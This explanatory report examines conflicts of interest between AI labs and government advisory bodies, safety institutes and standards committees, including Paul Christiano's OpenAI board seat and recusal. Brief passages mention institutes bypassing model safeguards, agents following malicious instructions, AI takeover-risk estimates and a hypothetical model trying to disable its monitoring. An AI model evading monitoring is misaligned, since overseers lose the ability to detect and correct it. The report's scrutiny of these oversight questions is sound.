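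After the commission closed, Schmidt, his deputy Robert Work and the commission's executive director continued its work at a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt fund. In 2023 Schmidt told a television interviewer that the industry should set its own guardrails because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible". Few people who defend giving executives seats on advisory boards would go that far. If he were right, governments could not tell good advice from self-serving advice and would be unwise to rely on either.

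### France's committee and the AI Act

In September 2023 the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed a committee to advise on generative AI. Its members included Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, who now sits on the UN's panel, was also a member, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. An economist and the chair of a university's board led the committee, whose other members included researchers and a trade unionist.

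The appointments came while EU negotiators were settling the AI Act. One of their last disputes was whether to put binding duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as Mistral and Meta. In November, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct for these developers instead of binding rules with penalties. Mensch had publicly argued for much the same approach, saying that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying models.

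Germany and Italy took the same position as France without having Mensch or LeCun on a committee, which is evidence against the idea that Mistral wrote France's position from inside the committee. Germany also had an AI company to protect, which suggests that governments defend their national champions whether or not they appoint the companies' executives to advisory bodies. The committee published its recommendations in March 2024, three months after negotiators had reached a deal, so any influence its members had on the talks must have come through private conversations. A former minister with shares in Mistral could have had those conversations without sitting on the committee.

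France got only part of what it wanted. The Act sets binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable, but it exempts open-source developers from some of the lighter duties. Mistral and Meta, which released open models, benefited from this exemption, as did many academics and small firms.

The committee's advice was mainly about money. It made 25 recommendations and asked for public investment of about €5 billion a year for five years. This would have helped Mistral much more than Meta, but the researchers on the committee also had reason to want it. As with Schmidt's commission, nearly all the other members could support the recommendation that most obviously benefited the executives.

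### The Homeland Security board

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board on AI in critical infrastructure. In April 2024 the department named the members, who included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Microsoft (Satya Nadella), Alphabet (Sundar Pichai) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Ten of the 13 company chiefs on the board led businesses that sold AI, chips, software or networks. The other three ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor, which would mostly be buying such products. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials held most of the remaining seats.

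Alejandro Mayorkas, who chose the members as Homeland Security secretary, said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which explained the absence of Meta and X. The order placed the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt advisory committees from the usual rules on open meetings. This was reasonable, since a frank discussion of how to attack a power grid should not take place in public, but it also let the department avoid the kind of lawsuit that had opened the records of Schmidt's commission.

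In November 2024 the department published a framework developed with the board. Its recommendations are voluntary and divide responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and government. The framework recommends that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. It also recommends that cloud providers vet their suppliers and report suspicious activity.

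The framework's voluntary form is poor evidence that four heads of frontier labs helped to write guidelines for themselves and made sure that nobody could enforce them. The department had no general power to impose rules on AI developers, so even a board of professors would have had to write a voluntary framework. NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which civil servants wrote and published in January 2023, is also voluntary. The recommendation on independent assessments was, if anything, a small burden on the labs, though several of them had already promised outside testing in 2023.

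A more useful test would be whether the text became weaker between drafts, but the department did not release a set of drafts with members' comments, and the published framework doesn't show who proposed or opposed each item. The board also did not last long enough for anyone to see whether companies followed its advice. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and that week the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including those of Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Huang.

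### The President's Council

Two members of that board, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and Jensen Huang, now advise Trump. *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (White House, 2026) lists 13 names, which also include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, the investor Marc Andreessen, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Catz had also served on Schmidt's commission. The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and David Sacks, who had earlier received ethics waivers for his investments.

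Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher on President Trump's science and technology advisory council. The researcher, physicist John Martinis, has also co-founded a quantum-computing company. The executive order behind the council calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The news service of AIP, a federation of physics societies, wrote that the list appeared to be a striking departure from councils under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. AIP added that the council may have up to 24 members and that the White House had promised more appointments, so the balance could still change.

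*Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) noted that Trump had left out Elon Musk and Altman. Amodei is not on the list either. Of the companies that develop the most capable models, only Meta had its chief executive on the council. Google had Brin, a large shareholder. A President can use seats like these to reward some labs and snub others, which is a different danger from capture by the industry as a whole. Ellison has some reason to support OpenAI, because his company, Oracle, supplies it with computing power and profits when it grows.

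The council's influence will be hard to measure because some members can already reach the President. In July 2025, eight months before the appointments, Huang met Trump, and within days Nvidia announced that it would resume sales of a restricted AI chip to China. That episode suggests that if the council recommended looser export controls next year and Trump agreed, Huang could have got the same result without a seat, even though his seat would look decisive. The seat may make his influence a little easier to see, since an advisory committee, unlike a private meeting, normally has to publish papers.

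### A Siemens chair in Brussels

The same problem arises outside the labs. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the German engineering company Siemens, to advise its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on increasing the use of AI in industry. Siemens does not develop frontier models, but it sells and uses industrial AI. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that the company had helped secure a rollback of EU rules on AI only weeks before his appointment.

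Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the file, said "They fought hard against AI rules for themselves" and added that they would now "get to decide" how Europe integrates AI. An adviser does not decide anything, but her irritation is understandable. The case against the post itself is weaker, because Siemens won its concession by lobbying before its chair had any official role, so the appointment cannot have caused the rollback. At most, the rollback is evidence of how much a company could already achieve in Brussels without such a role.

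Snabe's task is also narrower than the criticism implies. Advice on how factories can adopt AI might favour Siemens products, for example by recommending subsidies for the type of software Siemens sells, but it would have less bearing on how the EU tests frontier models. A fair assessment would compare his eventual recommendations with those of manufacturers that buy from Siemens's competitors and look for differences that only Siemens had reason to want.

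### The UN panel's rules

The UN panel's rules are meant to be stricter than those of any of these bodies. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess existing research without prescribing policy. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required every candidate to disclose all conflicts of interest, including any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Members must keep these disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

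Diplomats strengthened these terms as they negotiated. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. A later draft from the United Nations (2025) made disclosure compulsory. By July, the text also limited how many members could share an affiliation and required donors' contributions to the panel to be public. However, the early draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, while the final resolution refers only to "all conflicts of interest". This may make little practical difference, because interests that "may" affect impartiality include potential ones, but a member could now argue that a merely apparent conflict doesn't count.

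The resolution does not make members' declarations public and has no rule on recusal. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains part of the reason in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Nearly all governments wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies but disagreed about their own role in it, so they settled for a vague text and left the panel's leaders to write its procedures. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, member states decide the conflict-of-interest policy.

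### Who sits on it

Oweke counts four members whose main posts are at large US technology companies: Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. Only the first two clearly work for companies that train their own frontier models. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, though Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI.

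The members' biographies mention other business ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI. Five more members founded, co-founded or run smaller technology firms, including Román Orús of Multiverse Computing in Spain. This brings the total to ten of the 40 members with a current or apparently current business tie. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, has a past one. These ties vary widely. A small company that adapts language models for African languages could gain from strict rules on its American rivals, or lose if the rules also applied to it.

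Experts' ties to governments can also raise concerns. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. The United States objected to the whole panel and criticized "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen it, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The UN Secretary-General replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. This answered only part of the complaint, because a review can select excellent scientists and still leave the public unable to judge their ties.

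### Did company members soften the findings?

The panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026). In September the panel issued a brief, announced in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that was plainly unwelcome to OpenAI. The four company employees on the panel evidently could not prevent either publication. But Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and a brief about a Google or Meta system would be a harder test for Barral or Nickel.

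Members could still have made the text milder. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the General Assembly in June that members had felt pulled by governments and by a field that industry largely funds, but had resisted (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). She also said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so the report expressed the minimum of their concern. Under a rule like that, a few reluctant members can matter more than they would in a vote, because they can withhold their agreement until the others accept a weaker sentence.

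According to Bengio, members ranked and chose the working groups they wanted to join, so a lab employee could pick the subject closest to her employer's interests. But every member could read the drafts of all seven groups and attend their meetings, and a small editorial group was equally open. A company employee who tried to weaken a chapter would have done so in front of academics with no reason to help her. Outsiders could not observe the process, and the panel did not publish the drafts.

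A week after the UN's Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the panel for publishing no declarations of individual members' interests. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), they also complained that the panel had smoothed over its members' disagreements, noting only that no member endorsed every point. They added that this was not evidence of capture. Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

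Their most interesting criticism concerns the report's evidence more than the choice of members. The report warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from those developers and people close to them. If the UN had replaced all four company employees with professors, the professors would have cited much the same benchmark results. Access to data may therefore give the labs more influence over such a report than seats do, and conflict-of-interest rules for members would not reduce that influence.

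Critics also disagree about what a pro-industry report would look like. Tucker and colleagues thought the report gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and linked this to the research agendas of the panel's most prominent members. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the report's language hides the choices of the people who build and deploy AI, which suits their companies. Others would see a UN warning about catastrophic risk as contrary to what the labs want. Without agreement on what the labs want, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the report favors them.

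Tucker and colleagues compared the AI panel with three scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommended that the AI panel have public declarations, a standing committee to review them, and rules on recusal. The United Nations' *FAQ* answers the question of independence by saying that members must disclose their interests to the UN and serve in a personal capacity, but it gives readers no way to check that they do. It adds that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

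### Ties to funders

A tie to a lab's funder is different from a job at the lab. A donor who once financed a lab may have sold his stake, or may be funding researchers because he now worries about AI, so it is hard to guess whether he would want those researchers to treat the lab leniently or harshly.

On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel's brief on OpenAI, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, published in the British newspaper Byline Times, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. The resolution already assumes that some members will have conflicts, so this is less of an admission than it may seem. Still, it strengthens the argument for publishing the declarations, because readers should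 not have to learn of such ties from a newspaper.

The panel also has its own funders, which Tucker and colleagues named as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel had not published the amounts or any conditions. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public", and naming a donor arguably satisfies this. But the panel would depend much more on a donor that gave €2 million for staff than on one that gave €20,000 for travel. Money from technology fortunes is hard to avoid in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath it that it had also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

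### The executives' own UN commission

In July 2026 the UN and its telecommunications agency also convened the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include Jassy, now Amazon's chief executive, and a co-founder of Anthropic, as Common Dreams reported. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, co-chairs it with the President of Rwanda, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the other UN body. Executives can also brief the UN without joining one of its bodies. Amodei and Altman were due to brief the Security Council in September alongside Bengio, according to *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

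With both bodies at work in the same year, the UN has come closer than any national government to comparing scientists with executives. The comparison is still poor because the panel reviews evidence while the commission brings together business and political leaders, so their texts would differ even if they had the same members. A proper comparison would give two groups the same question and evidence, seat company employees in only one, and publish both groups' drafts. This would cost little by the standards of UN conferences and be more informative than another investigation of who knows whom.

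## Lab ties inside government AI safety institutes

The staff of an AI safety institute choose the tests, run them and write up the results. A tie to a lab could therefore do more harm there than on an advisory board, whose advice officials can ignore. The institutes still recruit heavily from the labs, because few other people know how to test a frontier model. Most of these recruits have left their old employers. The exception is Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

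### Christiano's two posts

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, looking for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched a project to test labs' models from outside. That project became the evaluator METR. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors.

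The US institute hired him as its head of AI safety in 2024. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He would also contribute guidance on conducting such tests and reducing the risks. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic's trust when he took the post. It also reported that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, lived together in the mid-2010s, a tie that few declaration forms would cover.

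On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he had joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, according to an agreement with California's attorney general that a reader quoted below his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*. He is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the business the foundation controls, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards.

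In 2024 Christiano gave up a role in governing one lab before he tested models for the government. Two years later he took a similar role at another lab, but he kept his government post and recused himself.

News reports disagree about whether he kept his post as an adviser. The foundation announced that he "is" a senior technical adviser at the institute, while Axios used the past tense. Financial News wrote that he had left the institute but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department, which is probably the same institute. The foundation's version is the most credible, because he would have had no reason to promise to recuse himself from a job he had left. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was still on OpenAI's board and safety committee in mid-November. It is less certain whether he was still an adviser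 at the institute by then. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as a former head of AI safety at the institute, which would be true whether or not he still advised it.

### What the recusal covers

According to a footnote to the foundation's announcement, Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The table shows how this promise would apply to some of the work he might do.

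| Work at the institute | Does the recusal cover it? |
|---|---|
| Testing an OpenAI model | Yes |
| Testing an Anthropic or Google model | Yes, because it is a model evaluation |
| Negotiating a testing agreement with OpenAI | Yes |
| Negotiating a testing agreement with Google | Probably not |
| Writing guidance on how every lab should test for biological risks | Unclear |
| Advising on how all labs should protect their models from theft | Unclear |
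| Reading a rival's test results without working on them | Unclear |

The ban on all evaluations is stricter than an ordinary recusal, which would have let him test the models of OpenAI's rivals.

In unclear cases, what Christiano can work on depends on what "OpenAI-related" means. He can help write guidance that affects every lab, including his own, if the term covers only matters that name OpenAI, but an adviser on frontier AI has very little left to do if it covers anything that affects the company. Section 208, the US conflict-of-interest law, favours the broader reading because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI's business. The announcement does not mention a waiver. It is only OpenAI's account of what a government official will do, and the institute would have to enforce any limits on his work.

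Information about rivals is harder to control. Recusal normally stops an official from taking part in a matter but not from hearing about it informally, and it cannot erase what Christiano learned in his years as a tester. If he knew that a Google model due out next month had failed a test for cyberattacks, OpenAI's committee might find that very useful when deciding whether to delay its own model.

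The recusal also keeps the institute from getting information that the public would want it to have. If Christiano learned on the committee that an OpenAI model had tried to disable its monitoring, he could not take part in the institute's response, and his duty of confidentiality to OpenAI might stop him from reporting it. These terms rule out most of the benefit that defenders of dual roles claim, which is that such roles bring a lab's knowledge into government.

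How much the institute would lose depends on how much testing he still did as an adviser, which is not public. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as ABC News reported, so it would struggle to replace an experienced tester. But the recusal has already removed him from that work. The institute would probably lose little more if he also resigned as an adviser, and outsiders could check a resignation much more easily than a recusal.

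### His reasons and his critics

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon, perhaps within months but perhaps not for several years, and feared that progress would then outrun efforts to keep the systems under control. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its practices.

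If he is right about the risk, taking the board seat makes sense, because OpenAI's committee can stop releases at one lab, while the institute can find a danger in any lab's model but can't stop its release. That isn't a reason to keep the government post, which his statement doesn't mention. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The US institute was one of the few outside bodies able to verify them, and he can no longer take part in its evaluations.

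One critic on the forum LessWrong resigned from Constellation, a community of AI safety researchers, over Christiano's appointment. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and he took the new role as a commitment not to speak frankly about them. Another thought that technical work for OpenAI was unethical but that a place on its safety committee was defensible, and trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if necessary.

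The discussion also revealed a tie that had not been public. Asked whether he had signed a promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left in 2021, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement. He rejected a reader's analysis of its legal and practical effects, and said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government. OpenAI announced in May 2024, soon after the institute hired him, that it would release former staff from such promises, so his probably overlapped only briefly with his government job. Even so, a government tester should not be under a private promise not to criticise a company whose models he tests, and a form that covers only money would not reveal one.

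In November, after joining the board, Christiano said on Patel's podcast that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This sounds higher than his September estimate, although he gave it much more loosely. According to Constantin, he also said that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, and that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano has clearly kept some independence if he wants his own company to suspend part of its core research. But he was speaking as a private citizen, mostly about the industry as a whole, and his independence would be tested more if OpenAI released a model against his advice.

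Financial News reported a broader suspicion that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. It noted that Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI plan, had joined OpenAI in July 2026, and that Anthropic had made Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, a director. Unlike Christiano, neither man kept a government post, so the companies may have gained contacts and know-how but not a serving adviser.

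### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the US institute. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Goldman wrote that the administration dismissed him after days on the job, and ABC News also described a director hired and fired within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still going through the hiring formalities when the department selected Fall. According to a note on her article, an earlier version had said he would leave the institute. Both accounts may be partly right, since a new employee can start work before the paperwork is complete.

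The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. A conflict of interest would have been a reasonable concern. As head of a small institute, Burns would have had to leave one of its most important subjects to a deputy if he recused himself from matters involving Anthropic. Any shares he still held would have made the problem worse.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic is still the likelier explanation. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The same administration gave David Sacks waivers for hundreds of investments. It also apparently accepted a recusal from Christiano, who had a current tie to OpenAI, while Burns's tie to Anthropic had ended. If company ties had been the main objection, officials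 could have used one of these milder remedies.

Poor coordination may also have played a part. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. That is consistent with a quarrel over who controlled the institute, in which opponents used Burns's old employer as a convenient argument against him.

### Who runs the institute now

Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute signed a testing agreement with Anthropic and published a test of one of the company's models. Kelly stepped down shortly after Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments". Goldman suggested that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have worsened its relations with Trump's advisers.

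Kelly had no post at Anthropic while she was director, and no public evidence suggests that she was discussing a job there at the time. The worry about such moves is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them later. Officials could also be tougher on those companies to show how much they know. Researchers have studied both possibilities among bank supervisors.

Fall also resigned early, in July 2026 after three months, which left the institute without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet 2026).

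In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Kratsios co-chairs the presidential council that includes Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, and before returning to government he worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data to labs. The institute could therefore be close to the industry through the officials it answers to, even if it had no lab employees on its staff.

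Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings in deference to the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the institute more prominence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support. This suggests OpenAI is not trying to avoid scrutiny, though it may prefer a federal institute it knows well to 50 state regulators.

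### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, often while continuing to pay their salaries. Private companies, including AI labs, cannot lend staff this way, but a donor who owns shares in a lab can fund an organisation that does.

The best-documented case is from the White House, not the institute. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan came on loan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to work on AI policy. Georgetown paid his salary, and the government reimbursed the university monthly. The center had received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports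 to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that fellows like these might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The financial connection is indirect and weak, because a donor's investment in a start-up would have had to influence a university center, and then a professor on leave from it. Buchanan also said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. If so, the money may have gone to people who already held these views. That would still give rich donors' views more weight in government, but it is a different problem from an official serving his employer's interests.

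The US institute has also recruited academics. Rob Reich, a political scientist, joined as a senior adviser in 2024 while on leave from Stanford University, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. His job included bringing in the views of civil society groups. A professor who can return to a secure post has less reason than most to please an AI lab.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has relied openly on former lab employees, who may know exactly where their old employers' tests are weak. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Christopher Summerfield, a research director, had been at DeepMind.

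Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor in AI start-ups, including Anthropic. Two months before his appointment in June 2023, he published an essay in the Financial Times calling for the race to build "God-like AI" to slow down. The government said it had agreed steps with him to manage his conflicts of interest, including selling stakes in companies that built general-purpose models. Anthropic's value has risen greatly since then, so an early sale probably cost him a lot of money. He would still have had an interest through Plural, a venture-capital firm he co-founded that backs European technology companies.

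People have also continued to move from government to AI labs. Matt Clifford, who helped set up the institute, joined Anthropic in September 2026, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, advises the company, according to Financial News.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under control. When the programme began in July 2025, the government named Zico Kolter to its expert advisory board. Kolter was already a director of OpenAI and chair of its safety committee, which Christiano has since joined. Anthropic was among the programme's first backers, and OpenAI became one in February 2026, so Kolter was advising on how to spend money from OpenAI and other funders. His conflict of interest is modest, because most alignment research would help every lab. It would matter more if the board had to choose between, for example, research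 on training safer models and research on how outsiders could catch a lab hiding a bad result.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, sits on the same advisory board. He does not work for a frontier lab, but Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, has won one of the programme's grants. The grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million and was funding 60 projects. The average grant would be £450,000 if all the money went to those projects, so LawZero's is large but not extraordinary.

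In October 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what role the board played in funding decisions and what interests its members had declared. The government answered that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not say what the members had declared or whether anyone had stood aside. Keeping the advisers out of grant decisions is a safeguard, but they also guide the programme's research focus, and someone who helps set priorities can favour his own organisation without seeing an application. Kahl notes that the government announced the board on the day it published the first call for proposals, so the members could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted them earlier.

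Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition to Mila, the research institute he founded, for staff to support the report. The government prepared the legally required conflict-of-interest assessment, but when a peer asked for it or a summary, the minister confirmed only that it existed. Bengio also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute.

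Kahl objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has to show that it considered how Bengio's roles affect one another, but he does not accuse Bengio of anything. This is a fair criticism of the institutions, and they could easily address it by asking advisers which of their other posts bear on the task. It doesn't show that Bengio would have given different advice if he had held fewer roles. He has warned about AI risk for years and would presumably have recommended alignment research without a grant.

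### Leniency in the published tests

If lab ties made the institutes lenient, their reports on connected labs should be less critical. The first two American reports, both published jointly with the British institute, described tests of models from companies that Christiano knew well. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, and the one on OpenAI's o1 came out in December.

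The report on Claude said that American testers had used publicly known methods to get round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The report on o1 covered the model's capabilities but included no comparable test of its safeguards. The o1 testers had only limited time, and Christiano's tie to Anthropic was more recent than his tie to OpenAI. Both facts weigh against reading the difference as a favour to OpenAI, his former employer.

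The American institute has been harsher about DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with no known ties to the institute's staff. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. Leniency towards American labs could produce this gap, but so could weaker safeguards at DeepSeek or political pressure to make Chinese models look bad. The British institute, which has senior staff from OpenAI and DeepMind, said in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. That is evidence against a general cover-up, but a statement about all the systems would not reveal a small favour to one lab.

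There are also too few labs for a statistical comparison. Five American companies have testing agreements with the US institute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Suppose the institute published one report on each, and a researcher ranked the five from mildest to harshest, treating OpenAI and Anthropic as the connected labs. Even if ties had no effect, those two would take the two mildest places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two labs out of five. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, so even the ranking that most strongly suggested favoritism would not meet that standard.

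More reports on the same five companies would help only a little, because models from the same lab tend to share safeguards. Google also probably doesn't count as unconnected, given how many testers have worked at DeepMind. The results could mislead in either direction. A lab that employs many safety researchers may have both more friends at the institutes and safer models, so an honest tester would give it milder reports. A lab that gives testers unusually deep access may get a harsher report than a secretive rival only because the testers find more.

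## Company staff on AI standards committees, by count and by interview

Standards committees expect companies to send staff, so a lab employee who joins one needs no waiver and rarely has to recuse themselves. Complaints about these committees concern how many company employees attend and which of them write the text.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. It had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The European organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. In the United States, NIST runs a consortium of companies, universities and other groups that helps the agency prepare guidance but does not vote on standards.

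### How a standard is made

Work on an international standard usually begins when a national standards body, such as Britain's BSI, proposes a topic. The countries on the committee vote on the proposal, and several must agree to provide experts. These experts form a working group and write a draft, the countries send comments, and the group revises the text. The countries then vote after a public enquiry. Under long-standing ISO and IEC rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps but give larger countries' votes more weight.

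The working group tries to settle disagreements by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major group with a stake in the matter. The convenor, who chairs the group, judges whether it has reached consensus and can decide that it has even if one person still objects. The editor maintains the text and proposes an answer to each comment.

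An editor's choice of one word can determine whether a clause is binding. In these documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a draft says that a company "shall" test its recruitment software for bias against older applicants, and the editor proposes "should" while answering forty comments, the test becomes a recommendation unless someone notices and insists on changing it back. National delegates can still object later, but few would reject a hundred-page document over that change.

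Companies with an internal policy also have an advantage in drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, explains in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that submits its own policy can set the starting point for everyone else.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave the drafters of the AI Act standards even more influence. To make up for delays, they let standards be published after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote, and assigned the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts.

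### Why JTC 21 matters in law

The AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most of the detail to standards. For example, a provider must reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the Act does not define what is acceptable. At the European Commission's request, JTC 21 is writing harmonised standards to fill such gaps. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

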